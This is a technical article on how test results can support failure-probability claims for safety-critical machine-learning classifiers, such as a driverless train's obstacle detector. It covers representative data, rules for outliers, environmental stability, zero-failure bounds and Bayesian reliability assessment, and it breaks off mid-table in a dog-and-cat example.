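# Representative data, outlier rules and a stable environment as conditions for safety-critical machine learning

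## The three conditions and where they come from

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. It suits tasks that nobody can spell out as rules, including some that affect safety, such as recognising a person on a railway track. Before a learned program may take over such a task, its makers have to argue that it will fail rarely enough, and much of that argument rests on tests. Tests show how the program performed on data collected earlier, while the argument concerns future inputs. Applying the test results to those inputs depends on three conditions: the data must represent the operating environment, clear rules must govern how engineers treat anomalies in the data, and the environment must stay the same. Two safety engineers, Jens Braband of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland,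 worked towards this list in 2020 and stated it in 2022.

### A camera that watches the track

A hypothetical driverless train has a camera facing along the track and a program that sorts each picture as "track clear" or "obstacle". Such a program, which assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, is called a classifier. When it outputs "obstacle", the train brakes. The dangerous mistake is to output "track clear" when somebody is on the rails; the opposite mistake mostly causes delays. The makers have frozen the program, so it does not change in service, and they claim that at most 1 in 10,000 of its decisions will be wrong in the dangerous way.

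The example is simplified but plausible. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a German research project, safe.trAIn, which drew up a trial safety argument for learned obstacle detection on a driverless regional train.

To build such a classifier, engineers collect pictures and label each with the correct answer. They use some of these pictures, the training data, to adjust the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers are correct as often as possible. They set aside others as test data, which they do not use for training or tuning. A program with enough parameters can fit accidental features of its training pictures, which is called overfitting, and then do badly on new pictures. Its score on the training data is therefore poor evidence of how often it will fail.

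Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018) point out in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* that training data serve to improve the classifier, while test data should reflect the conditions of operation. Developers often shuffle one pool of data and split it in two. This makes the two parts similar to each other, but it doesn't show whether either part resembles conditions on the railway.

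Many safety engineers would call the held-back pictures validation data, but that term means something else in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Deep learning developers split their data into training, validation and test sets. Osaka Metropolitan University explains, in a summary of research on the word's history, that the validation set is an intermediate aid against overfitting and has no part in the final evaluation. In safety engineering and regulation, validation is the final evaluation, which confirms that a finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has drawn attention to the same difference. If a developer hands over results from a "validation set", the data may have helped to shape the classifier, and an assessor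 who takes the results for final evidence will probably underestimate the probability of failure. "Test data" is therefore a safer name for the held-back pictures.

### Safety levels and the failure budget

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. Its general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. For functions that are needed at most once a year, the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists the limits as follows.

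| Level | Probability of a dangerous failure per demand | At most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by asking what harm a failure could do and what other protections exist. They do not need to look inside the device, so Braband and Schäbe (2020) conclude in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that a learned classifier gets its SIL the same way as any other control system.

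The difference lies in how one shows that the classifier meets its level. IEC separates random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software. Safety engineers treat faults in ordinary software as systematic and use strict development rules to prevent them, but do not usually quantify them. In a draft of the new edition of its software standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), IEC still holds that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. Braband and Schäbe count a learned classifier's wrong answers toward the limit for random failures, because it will give some wrong answers even if its developers followed every rule. In their toy example, a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right", the SIL 1 limit is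 0.1, of which they allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm.

By the same calculation, if the train's whole function has to meet the SIL 4 limit, a classifier that fails once in 10,000 decisions reaches that limit by itself, leaving no allowance for a broken camera or computer. Strictly, the table also does not apply to a camera in constant use, because the standard counts dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use. At one decision a second, 1 in 10,000 would mean a dangerous error about every three hours. The figure is best treated as a severe target for the tests to support. According to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025), published analyses of automated driving functions on railways assign levels from SIL 1 to, exceptionally, SIL 3, and the safe.trAIn project chose a 1% probability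 of failure on demand.

A classifier that is no longer updated gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Braband and Schäbe (2022) note in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* that an error found in validation will recur whenever the same data recur, and very likely when similar data do, so it could be called systematic rather than random. The randomness lies in which picture comes next. It therefore still makes sense to speak of a failure probability, but that probability describes the classifier and its environment together.

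### What the train meets, and how often

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as day and night, dry weather and rain, or certain lines only. Kuwajima and colleagues liken it to the scope of a warranty. The operational profile, which is easily confused with the ODD, adds how often each condition occurs. Their sample environment for an automated car has 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights.

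The failure probability depends on the percentages. If condition *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of all decisions, and the classifier fails in it with probability *p*ₖ, then overall

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Suppose the train's classifier fails once in 20,000 decisions in the first three conditions and once in 2,000 on rainy nights. With the shares above, *p* is 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.000095, just below the claimed 1 in 10,000. If the operator then runs more trains after dark in the wet season, so that rainy nights make up 20%, *p* rises to 0.00014 and the claim becomes false, even though the classifier is the same and every picture is still inside the ODD.

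### Reading requirements off a fitted line

The standards gave Braband and Schäbe little help. Even in 2025, Thomas and Conrad found that the European railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on its use, and that year's IEC draft leaves this to other documents. In 2020 Braband and Schäbe turned to statistics instead and asked what they would require of an ordinary statistical procedure if safety depended on its result. As their example they took the simplest procedure that every engineer knows from school, fitting a straight line to a set of points.

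The comparison is closer than it may look. A small neural network computes

*F*(*x*) = *v*₁φ(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *v*ₙφ(*w*ₙ·*x* + *b*ₙ),

where *x* is the input (here the brightness values of a picture), φ is a fixed function, and the *v*, *w* and *b* are the parameters. Training chooses the parameters so that *F* comes as near as possible to the correct answers, just as a statistician chooses the slope and height of a line. Larger networks nest such formulas inside one another. Braband and Schäbe credit the observation to Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, and their own contribution is to draw safety requirements from it.

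The argument for the three conditions uses four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each has eleven points. The averages, the spread and the correlation agree to about two decimal places, and all four sets yield the same fitted line, *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. Someone who saw only these figures would take the sets for the same data, but plotting them shows how different they are. In the first set, the points scatter around the line, and the fit is sound. The second set follows a smooth curve, so a straight line is the wrong model and more data of the same kind would not help. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a flatter line, and a single stray point tilts the fit away from them. In the fourth, ten points share one value of *x* and the eleventh is far from them. That one point determines the slope because the sample covers only two values of *x*.

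Braband and Schäbe concluded from these pictures that the model must be right, the training data must represent the real data, and there must be means to detect outliers. They added that one needs a measure of how good the fit is. The analogy does not prove anything about neural networks, but it carries over in the respect that matters, since a good summary figure can hide a bad fit in either case. Outliers are harder to see for a network's users than for Anscombe's readers, because nobody can plot a million-pixel picture as a point on paper and see that it lies apart from the rest.

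The condition of a stable environment has no counterpart in the quartet, whose data sets do not change. The 2020 paper introduces it separately, in its discussion of representative data. Training must take place in an environment typical of later use, "including all the changes in the environment", and every copy of the trained system must then operate in a similar one. The paper refers here to earlier work on software "proven in use", whose record in service counts as evidence, although a good record on one railway is weak evidence of how the software will perform on another.

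### The list of 2022 and its scope

Two years later the lessons had become requirements.

| Anscombe's data | Lesson in 2020 | Requirement in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Points far apart, badly sampled | Training data must be representative | Training and validation data must be representative of the operating environment |
| One stray point | There must be means to detect outliers, even to remove them | There must be clear rules for anomalies or "outliers" |
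| None | Copies of the system must operate in similar environments | The operating environment must not change |
| A curve fitted with a line | The model must be correct | The model must be flexible enough to approximate the true decision function, yet avoid overfitting |

The new wording changes the requirements in three ways. The data used for validation, on which the claim depends, must now be representative too. A rule for dealing with outliers replaces a tool for finding them. The environment must now stay unchanged, rather than merely be similar, which is a demanding condition for a railway. The paper presents the four conditions as a minimum, not a complete list. Railway standards add further requirements, including that the validation data have played no part in training.

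Unlike the others, the requirement on the model can be checked with good test data. A classifier will do badly on such data if its model is too inflexible or has overfitted, so the developers will find out. If the test data are bad, the test won't reveal the problem in this way. Whether a test result can be believed therefore depends on the first three requirements.

Braband and Schäbe consider only a classifier that makes a safety decision with no human to support or overrule it, and that does not change after entering service. A self-learning system goes on adjusting its parameters in operation, so the tests will have examined an earlier version of the program. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report by the two international standards bodies, makes the same point about continuous improvement, which gradually moves the function away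 from the behaviour that engineers tested. An assistance system that a person can always override normally needs no SIL, and safety then depends on whether that person is paying attention. Braband and Schäbe mention fatal accidents with automated cars in which the safety driver was distracted.

### What each condition protects

A full claim for the camera would be that, with 95% confidence, the classifier in service on this line gives a dangerously wrong answer in at most 1 of 10,000 decisions. The arithmetic is simple (*n* test decisions without an error give a limit of 3/*n*), and Braband and Schäbe remark that the problems lie elsewhere.

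The words "in service on this line" are justified only if the test data are representative. If the test pictures come mostly from dry afternoons, the error count may be accurate for those pictures but reflect easier conditions than those on the line.

The rules for anomalies keep engineers from deciding which failures to count after seeing the results. Suppose a classifier's only error in a test is missing a person in a picture blurred by a raindrop on the lens. The test has a failure if the engineers keep the picture, but no errors if they discard it as faulty. Braband and Schäbe describe a similar doubt about a training point on the border between two classes, which may represent a whole region of wrong answers or just be an outlier. Engineers who settle such cases after seeing the result can nearly always find a reason for the convenient choice. The 95% figure is then meaningless, because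 it is valid only if the procedure does not depend on the outcome.

A stable environment keeps the claim valid after the last test. On a railway line, trees can grow over the signals, the operator can move trains to night hours, and a new type of wagon can appear on the adjacent track. The test result still holds for the line as it was when the engineers tested it, but each such change makes the current line a little less like the one they tested.

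## How a test result becomes a claim about failure probability

Suppose the train's makers run the frozen classifier on *n* test pictures and it makes no dangerous error. Its failure probability *p* may still be well above zero, because a mediocre classifier can pass a short test by luck. The limit of 3/*n* is the largest *p* at which a test of *n* pictures without a dangerous error is still plausible.

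### The zero-failure bound

Let the tests be independent, which means that the result of one tells nothing about the result of the next. A classifier with failure probability *p* then passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5% where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any classifier worse than that would have made at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Solving the equation exactly and rounding up gives these test sizes:

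| Limit on *p* | Error-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The train's claim of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 decisions without a dangerous error.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If a classifier's failure probability *p* exceeds the limit, the procedure will wrongly pass it at most one time in twenty. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, instead describes the 95% as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the software meets the limit. Strictly, that reading requires an assumption, made before the test, about how likely each value of *p* is. If every value between 0 and 1 is assumed equally likely, the two readings nearly coincide, since the probability that *p* exceeds a limit *b* after *n* tests without failure is (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹.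 Under other assumptions, they can differ widely.

A test with errors can still support a weaker claim. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the general formula, which replaces the 3 with about 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two. With 30,000 test pictures, a single missed person raises the limit from 1.0 to 1.6 in 10,000, and the makers would need about 47,000 pictures to support their original claim. That claim can therefore depend on whether engineers may exclude one blurred picture from the test.

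It also matters which decisions are counted in *n*. Most pictures from the train show an empty track, where a dangerous error is impossible. On a line where one picture in 20,000 shows a person, a program that always output "track clear" would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. An assessor should therefore ask for a second limit that covers only pictures with an obstacle, and count only those pictures towards it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) sets a permitted miss rate for images that contain a sign, in requirements for an aircraft braking system that must recognise "No Entry" signs at airports.

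### From decisions to hours

For functions in continuous use, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 0.05 at *T* ≈ 3/λ.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives a reason why ordinary software could fail at a constant rate even though its faults are there from the start. Each fault causes a failure only when particular inputs trigger it. If many faults act independently, each is rarely triggered, and the outside influences that trigger them are random with statistics that stay the same, then by a limit theorem the combined stream of failures approaches a Poisson process, in which failures occur independently at a constant rate. The system must also restart and continue running after each failure.

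The software company itemis lists the standard's ranges for the probability of failure per hour as one in a million to one in 100,000 for SIL 1 and one in a billion to one in 100 million for SIL 4. The number of test hours required depends on which end of the range one uses.

| Basis | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the band (the actual limit) | 300,000 hours | 300 million hours |
| Lower end of the band | 3 million hours | 3 billion hours |
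| Braband and Schäbe, 2020 | 3 million hours | 300 million hours |

Ladkin uses the upper end of each SIL's range of failure probabilities. Analog Devices found that a table in an annex to the standard, which requires 30 million hours at SIL 2, uses the lower end. The company suggests this is because the software may be only one part of a safety function and so be allowed only a tenth of the function's failure probability. Either convention is defensible, but neither produces both figures in the 2020 paper. Each SIL is a factor of ten stricter than the one below, so the hours for SIL 1 and SIL 4 should differ by a factor of 1,000, but the paper's figures differ by a factor of 100. The SIL 1 figure probably follows the annex's convention by mistake. In 2015 the same two engineers had given 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which is the figure that follows from the upper end.

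A hundred trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would collect 300,000 hours in about seven months, but would need 600 years to collect 300 million. Braband and Schäbe therefore argue in their 2022 paper that tests or experience in service can usually demonstrate only low safety integrity levels such as SIL 1, and that higher levels need an analytical model of the data.

A machine can be dangerous despite a long record without failures. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was involved in at least six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband assume about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose and count them as operating hours. By the rule of three, that record supported an upper limit of 6 failures per 100,000 hours. By January 1987, the number of treatments had roughly doubled and there had been six failures, which is also 6 per 100,000. The exposure figures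 are guesses, and the makers probably changed the software in between, but the calculation shows that even 50,000 treatments without a failure can rule out very little.

### The five premises

The derivation relied on several assumptions, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows where they enter. A frozen program makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, so its failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs on which it is wrong. A test draws inputs at random and checks whether any of them is one of these. The result tells us about the train's future only if five premises hold.

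| Premise | What secures it |
|---|---|
| The test cases come from the same joint distribution of pictures and correct answers as operation | Representative data |
| The test cases are independent of one another | Representative data, if the condition also covers how engineers collect the cases |
| The classifier is frozen, and nobody has tuned it on the test cases | None of the three conditions; a separate rule must keep test data out of development |
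| The distribution stays the same for as long as the claim runs | A stable environment |
| The engineers count every case and label it correctly | Rules for anomalies secure the counting; the labels need checks of their own |

The word "joint" is needed because the correct label can change while the pictures stay the same. If the operator decides that a fallen branch now counts as an obstacle, the old test pictures still look like today's track, but those showing fallen branches have the wrong labels.

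Schäbe and Braband require a record of all failures and of all time in use, including when a unit was out of service. Ladkin and Littlewood go further and require perfect failure detection, even of failures masked by other failures. Human image labels rarely meet that standard, and labelling errors are unlikely to be random. For example, a person in dark clothes at dusk is hard for both the classifier and the labellers to see. If the labellers miss half of the people the classifier misses, the test detects only half of the classifier's dangerous errors. A test that records no dangerous errors then limits *p*/2 to 3/*n*, so the upper bound on *p* is 6/*n*.

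Labels collected in operation can also be uncertain, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe for a driverless car's safety monitor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. When the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, nobody knows whether braking was necessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Braband and Schäbe suggest running a classifier in idle mode, without control over the train. This largely avoids the problem because the classifier's output cannot change the events that determine the right answer.

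Tuning a classifier on the test pictures makes it more likely to pass by chance. A classifier with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If its makers try twenty such versions on the same pictures and present whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, provided the versions err on different pictures.

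In an early paper, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed using an upper limit on a classifier's error to help calculate how often the whole system causes a hazard. If the limit was too high, the developers would add training data, especially rare and borderline cases, and repeat the procedure. Kaindl and Kramer recognized that hand-picked additions can break the assumption that training and test data share a distribution. They relied partly on theoretical limits computed from the training data, but reported that these still differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude. Testing on fresh data after each round avoids both problems but requires a new test set every time.

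**Independence.** The formula assumes that the tests are independent. At one decision a second, a camera collects 30,000 pictures in eight hours and twenty minutes, but consecutive pictures are nearly copies of each other, so one good day does not justify approving a driverless train. If the 30,000 pictures show 300 scenes, with a hundred pictures of each, and the classifier gets either all the pictures of a scene right or all of them wrong, the makers have only 300 independent tests. Their limit on the failure probability is then 1 in 100.

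Pai's aircraft system shows how dependence between misses affects a safety target. The system takes twelve consecutive images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. The classifier is allowed to miss the sign in up to 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the probability of seven or more would be about 0.00005, below the target of 0.0002. If instead a sign missed in one image is missed in all twelve, the probability is 0.1, which is 2,000 times higher. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and uses the independent model only to set requirements, not to verify them. Verification therefore has to count missed signs over whole approaches, because a classifier could meet the requirement for single images and still miss one sign in ten.

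The general remedy is to enlarge the unit of test in this way. For software that remembers earlier inputs, Ladkin counts everything from one restart to the next as a single trial. For the train, one encounter with an obstacle would be a single trial, however many pictures the camera takes. This reduces the number of trials, and copying existing ones does not make up for the loss. Braband and Schäbe warned in 2022 that drawing new samples from an old one mostly reproduces the old one. They think simulation can help, but only if it brings in new cases.

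### What a wrong mix of cases costs

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, "Not merely similar; but identical." In their example, a certain combination of inputs switches software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which the safety function routinely fails. The supplier's records contain no such episode. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs match the record in every other respect.

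One can calculate how much similarity is worth. Let *P* be the distribution of pictures with their correct answers in the test and *Q* the one in operation. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of cases:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over all sets *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

For a fixed classifier, the failure probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most this distance. The proof takes two lines:

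A fixed classifier makes errors on a fixed set *E* of cases, so its failure probability is *P*(*E*) under *P* and *Q*(*E*) under *Q*. The total variation distance TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all measurable sets *A*, including *E*, so |*P*(*E*) − *Q*(*E*)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

Now let the train's classifier have a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on the kind of pictures in the test. In operation, 1% of decisions fall in a situation that the test did not contain, say snow on the lens, and there it fails 20% of the time. Its failure probability in service is

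0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0021,

or about 21 in 10,000. The distance between the distributions is 0.01, so the bound would have allowed as many as 101 in 10,000. More tests of the old kind would not uncover the problem, however many the makers ran. A test of 30,000 pictures with the right mix would contain about 300 from the new situation and some 60 errors, and nobody could miss it.

The same calculation shows when a bad situation is rare enough to ignore. If the makers relaxed their claim to 2 in 10,000, a situation with 20% errors could make up at most 1 in 2,000 decisions.

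Whether "identical" is too strong a word depends on the claim. If the input that triggers the maintenance mode makes up one demand in 1,000, it adds at most 0.001 to the failure probability. That is ten times the train's limit of 0.0001 but a hundredth of the SIL 1 limit of 0.1. However, Ladkin interprets the word too strictly in arguing that the exact inputs of the past would have to occur again. Two samples can come from the same distribution without sharing a single member. If exact repetition were required, no test of a camera classifier could support a claim about its failure probability, because the train's camera never records exactly the same picture twice.

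Two cases show how conditions in use can differ greatly from those in the records without anyone noticing. Assessors once examined a program whose developer assured them that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. They switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Nobody had listed the signal as an input, so nobody could have compared its distribution in the records with its distribution in use. In the second case, the Ariane 5 rocket took over a navigation component from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband credit the component with 116 missions without an error, which supports an upper limit of about 2.6% on the probability of failure per mission. Ariane 5 had a different flight path with greater horizontal acceleration, and the component failed on the maiden flight in 1996. The Ariane 4 record was probably accurate, but it did not cover the new flight conditions.

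### A worked example with a model of the data

The 3/*n* bound treats the classifier as a black box. Someone who knows the mathematical form of the data can use fewer examples, and Braband and Schäbe work this out for their toy system that sorts objects into "left" and "right".

Each object has one measured value. The values of left objects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*. Those of right objects follow another, with a higher mean *m*′ and standard deviation *σ*′. The system outputs "left" if the value is at most a threshold *z*, and otherwise "right". With Φ(*u*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *u*, the two error probabilities are

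α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*) for a left object that the system puts on the right, and
β = Φ((*z* − *m*′)/*σ*′) for a right object that it puts on the left.

Suppose α is the dangerous error. In practice the engineers don't know *m* and *σ*. They have *n* examples of left objects, with average *x̄* and sample standard deviation *s*. To be safe, they should replace *m* and *σ* with the least favourable values consistent with the examples. Because α grows when the left group moves up towards the threshold or spreads out, they need upper limits for both *m* and *σ*. For β they would need a lower limit for *m*′, because β grows when the right group moves down, and again an upper limit for the spread.

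Both limits come from textbook results. The quantity (*n* − 1)*s*²/*σ*² follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Let *c* be the value below which it falls with a small probability γ. With probability 1 − γ it lies above *c*, and solving for *σ* gives

*σ* ≤ *s* √((*n* − 1)/*c*).

The quantity √*n* (*x̄* − *m*)/*s* follows a t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Let *t* be the value that it exceeds with probability γ. By symmetry it lies above −*t* with probability 1 − γ, so

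*m* ≤ *x̄* + *t s*/√*n*,

and in the same way *m*′ ≥ *x̄*′ − *t*′*s*′/√*n*′, where *t*′ belongs to the size of the right sample. In words, Braband and Schäbe ask for exactly these limits. Their printed formulas have the signs the other way round, with a lower limit for the left mean and an upper limit for the right one, which moves the groups apart and makes the system look better than the data allow. Their formula for the spread also leaves open which tail of the chi-squared distribution they mean, and the wrong tail gives a "limit" smaller than *s*.

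The algorithm was allowed a failure probability of 0.05. Each of the two limits fails with probability γ, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 2γ. Counting every such case as a failure of the algorithm gives a total of α + 2γ, which Braband and Schäbe split as 0.05 = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125. They note that adding the chance that an object is misplaced (α) to the chance that the estimate is off (2γ) makes sense only in a Bayesian interpretation, where the unknown parameters also have probabilities.

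Correcting the sign for the mean makes a material difference. Suppose 100 left examples have average 0 and standard deviation 1. The upper limits are then 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the standard deviation, and the threshold has to be 2.56 to keep α at 0.025. If the parameters were known exactly, 1.96 would be enough. With the printed sign, the threshold would be 2.10, and α calculated with the correct limits would be 0.057, which is more than the entire budget.

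Braband and Schäbe do not work out the calculation for SIL 4. If the algorithm again gets half the limit, 0.00005, and splits it in the same proportions, the threshold rises to about 6.1 standard deviations. A direct test of that limit would take 60,000 error-free cases. The model seems to need only 100 because it assumes a bell curve. None of the 100 examples is likely to lie beyond three standard deviations, so they provide almost no evidence about what happens at six, and one odd object in 10,000 would invalidate the claim. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. Nobody has such a model for pictures of a railway line.

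### Doubt about the premises themselves

Before a test, assessors usually know something about how carefully the developers worked and how similar classifiers have performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*, which the test results then update. But few people can justify a complete prior, and at very small failure probabilities its shape can decide the result.

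Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that *p* is at most 1 in 100,000", and the method searches through every prior that agrees with it for the one that gives the least support to the claim. Let *a* be that initial confidence, *g* the development goal it refers to, and *b* the limit to demonstrate, with *g* below *b*. After *n* independent tests without an error, the lowest justifiable confidence that *p* is at most *b* is

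*a*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

The formula assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's initial confidence. If the classifier is good, it only just meets the goal. If it is bad, it only just exceeds the limit, where it is most likely to pass the test without a failure. For the train's limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the classifier meets the goal reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean decisions. One who starts at 50% needs about 33,000. "Conservative" therefore refers to how the method fills in what the assessor left unspecified, and the method does not protect against an unjustified initial confidence of 90%.

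In 2026, the software reliability researchers Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when the premises of the calculation are uncertain. To model doubt about independence, they let the chance of an error depend on the previous outcome and assumed an assessor who is confident, but not certain, that no such dependence exists. In their example, the limit is 1 in 100, the goal is 1 in 10,000, and no failure ever occurs. If the assessor is certain of independence, the worst-case confidence keeps rising with the number of tests, but with any doubt at all, it rises at first and eventually falls towards zero.

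More successes can lower confidence in a classifier if its errors might come in clusters. A classifier that exactly meets the goal of 1 error in 10,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making 100,000 independent decisions without an error. A much worse classifier whose errors cluster, for example on a few foggy days a year, can easily have a clean run of that length between two clusters. A long enough run makes clustering the better explanation, however unlikely it seemed at the start. This is a worst case over all priors that fit the assessor's statement, and a clean record does not by itself make a classifier suspect. But more cases under the same conditions cannot settle whether the cases are independent. That requires other evidence, such as tests on many separate days and stretches of line. The stronger the initial confidence that the cases are independent and the goal is met,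 the longer the simple calculation stays close to the cautious one.

A test log may show that the classifier was wrong without showing whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. This missing detail doesn't affect the result while there are no failures, but it can matter enormously after a single one. In one example, the goal is a failure probability of about 1 in 9 billion, and the failure comes after some 900 billion clean cases. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and can justify a smallest plausible rate for each type, needs about 10 trillion more clean cases to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores the types needs only about a thousandth as many.

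If the assessor knows the type of error but cannot justify such a minimum rate, the confidence drops to zero and no number of successes can raise it. The sceptic can then argue that a good classifier would never make this type of error, so the one observed error proves the classifier is bad. If the calculation leaves out the type, the sceptic can no longer argue this. A calculation that is cautious at every step can therefore end in an optimistic claim, because its result is the worst case only for the evidence it includes.

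Salako and Muhammad offer a way to use records that are already incomplete. If a record shows two failures but not their types, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false alarms, two misses, and one of each, and claims only the lowest of the three. Their method still assumes that the labels are correct and the environment is stable, and they restrict its results to the time between significant changes in the software or its surroundings.

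## What it means for data to be representative

A limit such as 3/*n* applies to the train's future operation only if the test pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures in service. Engineers and regulators usually ask, more loosely, for "representative" data. The word has at least six meanings, most of which do not support a claim about failure probability.

### Six meanings of one word

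In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers inside and outside science used the phrase "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, take over the six senses that they found. For the train's pictures, the senses would come to this:

| Sense | What "our pictures are representative" would mean |
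|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The makers say so and give no reason |
| Absence of selection | Nothing favoured some pictures over others, such as a habit of recording only in good weather |
| Miniature | Rain, darkness, people and empty track have the same shares in the data as in operation |
| Typical case | The pictures show ordinary scenes, such as an adult crossing in daylight |
| Coverage | Every relevant condition occurs, in whatever proportion |
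| Named sampling method | The makers state how they drew the pictures, and the word refers to that method |

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked for these senses in 140 papers that presented new data sets at two machine learning conferences in 2021. Nearly all the papers described their data collection. 93 also relied on coverage and only 25 on the miniature, while 12 asserted without support that their data were representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend three measurable concepts instead: reflection (the sample has the population's proportions), coverage, and representatives (single examples that each stand for a group).

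Data used to estimate a failure probability must reflect how often each condition occurs in operation, because each condition contributes to the probability according to its share of operation. When machine learning researchers call their data representative, they often mean something that a safety assessor cannot use directly. A data set with one picture of every condition covers the whole operational design domain, but it gives almost no information about how often the classifier will fail. A data set of typical cases is the least suitable, because it leaves out the unusual scenes in which a classifier is most likely to fail.

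*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the ideal of a sample as a miniature of the population to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, when many colleagues trusted only full counts. No sample can be a miniature in every respect, because its proportions would have to match the population's for every variable, including those that nobody recorded, and for every combination of variables.

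Combinations of properties are easy to overlook. The earlier mix was 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. A test set with 30% fine days, 40% fine nights and 30% rainy days has the right shares of rain and darkness but no rainy nights. With the error rates assumed earlier, the failure probability estimated from this test set would be about 0.00005 instead of 0.000095. A claim that data are representative should therefore name the properties and combinations of properties in which they match. It needs to cover only those that affect the classifier's chance of error.

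### Relevant, complete, balanced or merely plentiful

Data can be relevant or complete without being representative. They are relevant if they bear on the task. For a system that detects people on railway tracks, pictures from a car's dashboard may be relevant because they show many people, but unrepresentative because they show few rails. Data are complete, or have coverage in its strictest form, if they contain every condition of the operational design domain, or every combination of conditions, in any proportion.

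Balance usually means equal numbers from each group, which matches operation only if the groups are equally common there. However, some engineers call data "balanced" when its proportions match reality, so it helps to check which meaning a document uses. Increasing the sample size helps least, because a larger sample with the wrong mix makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tells dogs from cats. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its makers promise a customer in Germany that it will be right in 90% of cases. Two experienced testers check the promise with 1,000 pictures each.

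| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
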